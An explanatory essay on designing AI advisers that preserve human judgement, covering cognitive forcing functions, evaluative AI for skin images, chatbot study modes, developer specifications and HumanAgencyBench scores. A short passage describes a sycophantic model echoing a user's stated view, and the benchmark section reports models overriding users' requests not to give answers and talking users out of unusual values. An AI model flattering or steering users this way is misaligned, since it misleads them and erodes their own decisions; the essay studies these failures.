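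Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people stop and think before they settle on an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a "diagnostic time-out" makes doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These steps reduced people's acceptance of bad suggestions more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

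Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition. People were also worse at rejecting wrong answers when they saw only part of the AI's solution than when they saw all of it. In five other studies that the paper summarises, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This may explain why the forcing steps failed, since making people pause may achieve little if they still have no practical way to check the answer.

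These experiments mostly involve one decision at a time, whereas conversations with chatbots continue over many turns. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions three steps that might suit chatbots better: users read the material first, highlight what matters, and form their own view. It also criticises designers for adding friction to a finished product instead of deciding from the start which parts of the work the person should do.

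Another variant shows counterarguments after the user takes a position. The woman says her father should stop driving, and the assistant points out that the village has no bus and that he has driven through that junction safely for thirty years. Evidence for this kind of prompt dates back to 1984, when Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite made them assess evidence more fairly, while telling them to be fair and unbiased did not. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems play devil's advocate in this way. It distinguishes this kind of friction from clutter and slow replies, which tire people without making them think. The paper offers an argument and a plan for measurements, but no trial with users.

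Asking for the user's view first shows a sycophantic model what to agree with. The woman would then feel that an independent adviser had confirmed her judgement. A designer could avoid this by having the model write its answer before it reads hers and show it to her only after she has given her own. The two answers would then be independent, as in the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately.

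### Evidence without a verdict

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI advisers should stop recommending answers. In his approach, called evaluative AI, people suggest possible answers and the system supplies the evidence for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of skin. A doctor who suspects melanoma can select that diagnosis and see which features of the image count for and against it, then do the same for a harmless mole.

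The tool measures the evidence with a standard formula:

weight of a feature = log (how common it is with this diagnosis ÷ how common it is without it)

Suppose 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 20% of other marks. The ratio is 3, so an irregular border counts in favour of melanoma, with a weight of 1.10. If an even colour appears in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other marks, the ratio is a quarter and the weight is −1.39. When the features are otherwise unrelated, their weights can be added. A mark with both features has a total weight of −0.29, so a doctor who began with a 20% suspicion of melanoma should lower it to about 16%.

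A tool that shows the doctor all the weights has nearly given her a verdict, because she can add them up. She contributes her starting suspicion and anything the image leaves out, such as a patient's report that the mark has doubled in size since spring. This design works only if she uses that knowledge as well as the total.

Two studies disagree about whether people make better decisions when an AI gives them evidence for and against each possibility. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people decided more accurately with this evidence than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They relied less on the AI, though they also ignored it slightly more often when it could have helped. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants made little use of the evidence.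 Miller proposed the approach, which isn't a reason to dismiss his team's result but does make further independent tests more valuable.

The father's case is harder for evaluative AI than a skin image is. A system can estimate how often poor night vision leads to crashes, but it can't determine from data how much crash risk is worth accepting for a weekly card game. It could list the considerations without numbers, as a good chatbot already does when someone asks for both sides.

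### Study modes

Commercial chatbots already offer a version of the Socratic assistant. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), ChatGPT's Study Mode guides learners through a problem with questions and hints instead of showing the full answer straight away, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding as it goes. A pupil who asks a chatbot to work out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 might first have to say what a half is in eighths. She then subtracts to get 3/8 and multiplies by 5/6 herself before the chatbot confirms that the answer is 5/16.

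According to that paper, from October 2025, no one had yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classes. Researchers have tested many specially built tutors, but, as Contractor and Reyes point out, those trials are less informative about the chatbots students use in practice.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, an online platform randomly connected her to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a model Google had tuned for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it. Pupils helped by LearnLM then solved about 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by a human tutor alone. The result is impressive, but a pupil using a study mode at home has no tutor checking the messages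 and no platform deciding when she needs help.

The best independent evidence is still the Turkish mathematics trial. A guided tutor prevented the harm that an unrestricted chatbot did, but pupils who used the tutor did no better on the exam than those without AI. *Beyond Access* (2026) followed students in one summer statistics course, some of whom were trained to use a chatbot for hints and reasoning. The trained students asked for more help of that kind, and students who used the chatbot that way showed a promising pattern on a later quiz without AI. But the study didn't assign students at random, and the trained students also got extra reminders and attention.

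### What do developers ask of their models?

Most people will never switch on a study mode, so the default behaviour of chatbots matters more. Developers describe the behaviour they want in long public documents, such as the one Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026). *Claude's Constitution* accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If the person has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account.

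This is close to Koralus's test, since both depend on what the user would still accept after reflection. Askell and Carlsmith also want people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI is reliable, as trust in a good encyclopedia does. But they warn Claude against lecturing, paternalism and needless clarifying questions. A model that follows all this guidance has to guess from a few lines of text whether a user wants an answer or wants to learn how to reach one.

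OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more weight on preventing models from steering users. The February 2025 version tells models to help users make their own best decisions and never to steer them to pursue an agenda of the model's own. A model could follow that rule and still routinely give users finished answers.

Documents like these show what a company intends. To measure what models do, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, gave 25 of them 3,000 messages from simulated users and had another AI model score the replies. The tests cover six kinds of behaviour, of which these are the most relevant:

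| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out something essential | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Has an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between it and something like money | 42.1% |

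The score for learning is worse than it looks because these users had explicitly asked the models not to give the answer away. The typical reply explained each step and then gave the answer anyway. A reply that asked excellent questions but ended with the solution would lose seven of its ten points. The test doesn't measure whether a model encourages learning when nobody has asked it to, which is the more common situation.

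In early tests, models nearly always left major decisions to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. Models then typically hesitated before recommending something. Anthropic's models deferred to the user most often, at 59.5%, and xAI's least often, at 17.8%. Whether deferring is good for the user is a matter of opinion, since someone who has thought about a job offer for a month may reasonably want a clear recommendation.

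Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. They were more willing than other models to talk users out of eccentric values. A model trained to push back for the user's benefit may do so even when the user has chosen to care about something unusual.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people score some of the replies. The AI judge agreed moderately well with their average score, and better than individual people agreed with one another, which reflects how vague "agency" is as much as how good the judge is. Each test was a single message, and none measured whether a real person's judgement got better or worse. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores can't show whether Anthropic's 2026 document has changed anything.

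Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of the problem. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, and to disregard or reverse the system's output. But people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it, and the article doesn't prescribe friction or any other particular remedy. An ordinary chatbot that advises a daughter about her father's driving would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

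### What if people just want the answer?

Users can easily avoid most of these designs. Study modes are optional, so a pupil who wants to copy her homework can open an ordinary chat. But people may dislike questions less than designers fear. In the trial by Sabouri and colleagues, several participants complained about the questions, but participants on average ranked the Socratic style about level with direct answers. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should accept some dissatisfaction, because users may prefer validation to challenge. Their case is weaker for private questions, because they were writing about public debate, where one person's careless thinking affects everyone else.

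More worryingly, forcing steps seem to help people who already enjoy thinking the most, so a chatbot that imposed them on everyone could widen the gap between those people and the rest. Making answers easier to check may be fairer than adding these steps. For example, a link to the exact line of the licensing rules helps people equally, whether or not they enjoy puzzles.

Slower help also takes more of people's time. Suppose a forcing step takes 18 seconds and lets people catch an extra fifth of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people catch one more error in every 50 questions, which takes 15 minutes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they catch one more in every 500, which takes two and a half hours. That much time is worth spending to catch an error in a drug dose, but not in a film recommendation. The calculation leaves out any practice people gain from the step.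 That practice might justify the step even if the AI were always right, but no trial described here has measured it over months. Enríquez and colleagues sensibly suggest using AI to make information easier to reach, but not to speed up deliberation.

Forcing people to reflect is also paternalistic, at least when only they would bear the consequences of a mistake. A hospital that makes doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is not being paternalistic, because it is protecting patients. When only the user is at risk, a designer could require reflection by default and let users turn the requirement off. But that default is a nudge, and Koralus's objections to nudges would apply to it even though its purpose is to make people think.

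He would have fewer objections if the user chose when the assistant should ask for her view before answering. The woman could tell her assistant to give her bus times and eyesight rules immediately, but to ask what she thinks first on anything to do with her family. She would have to do this before she was tired and wanted the answer, and know which decisions she cares about making herself. The assistant could reasonably ask her once which decisions those are.
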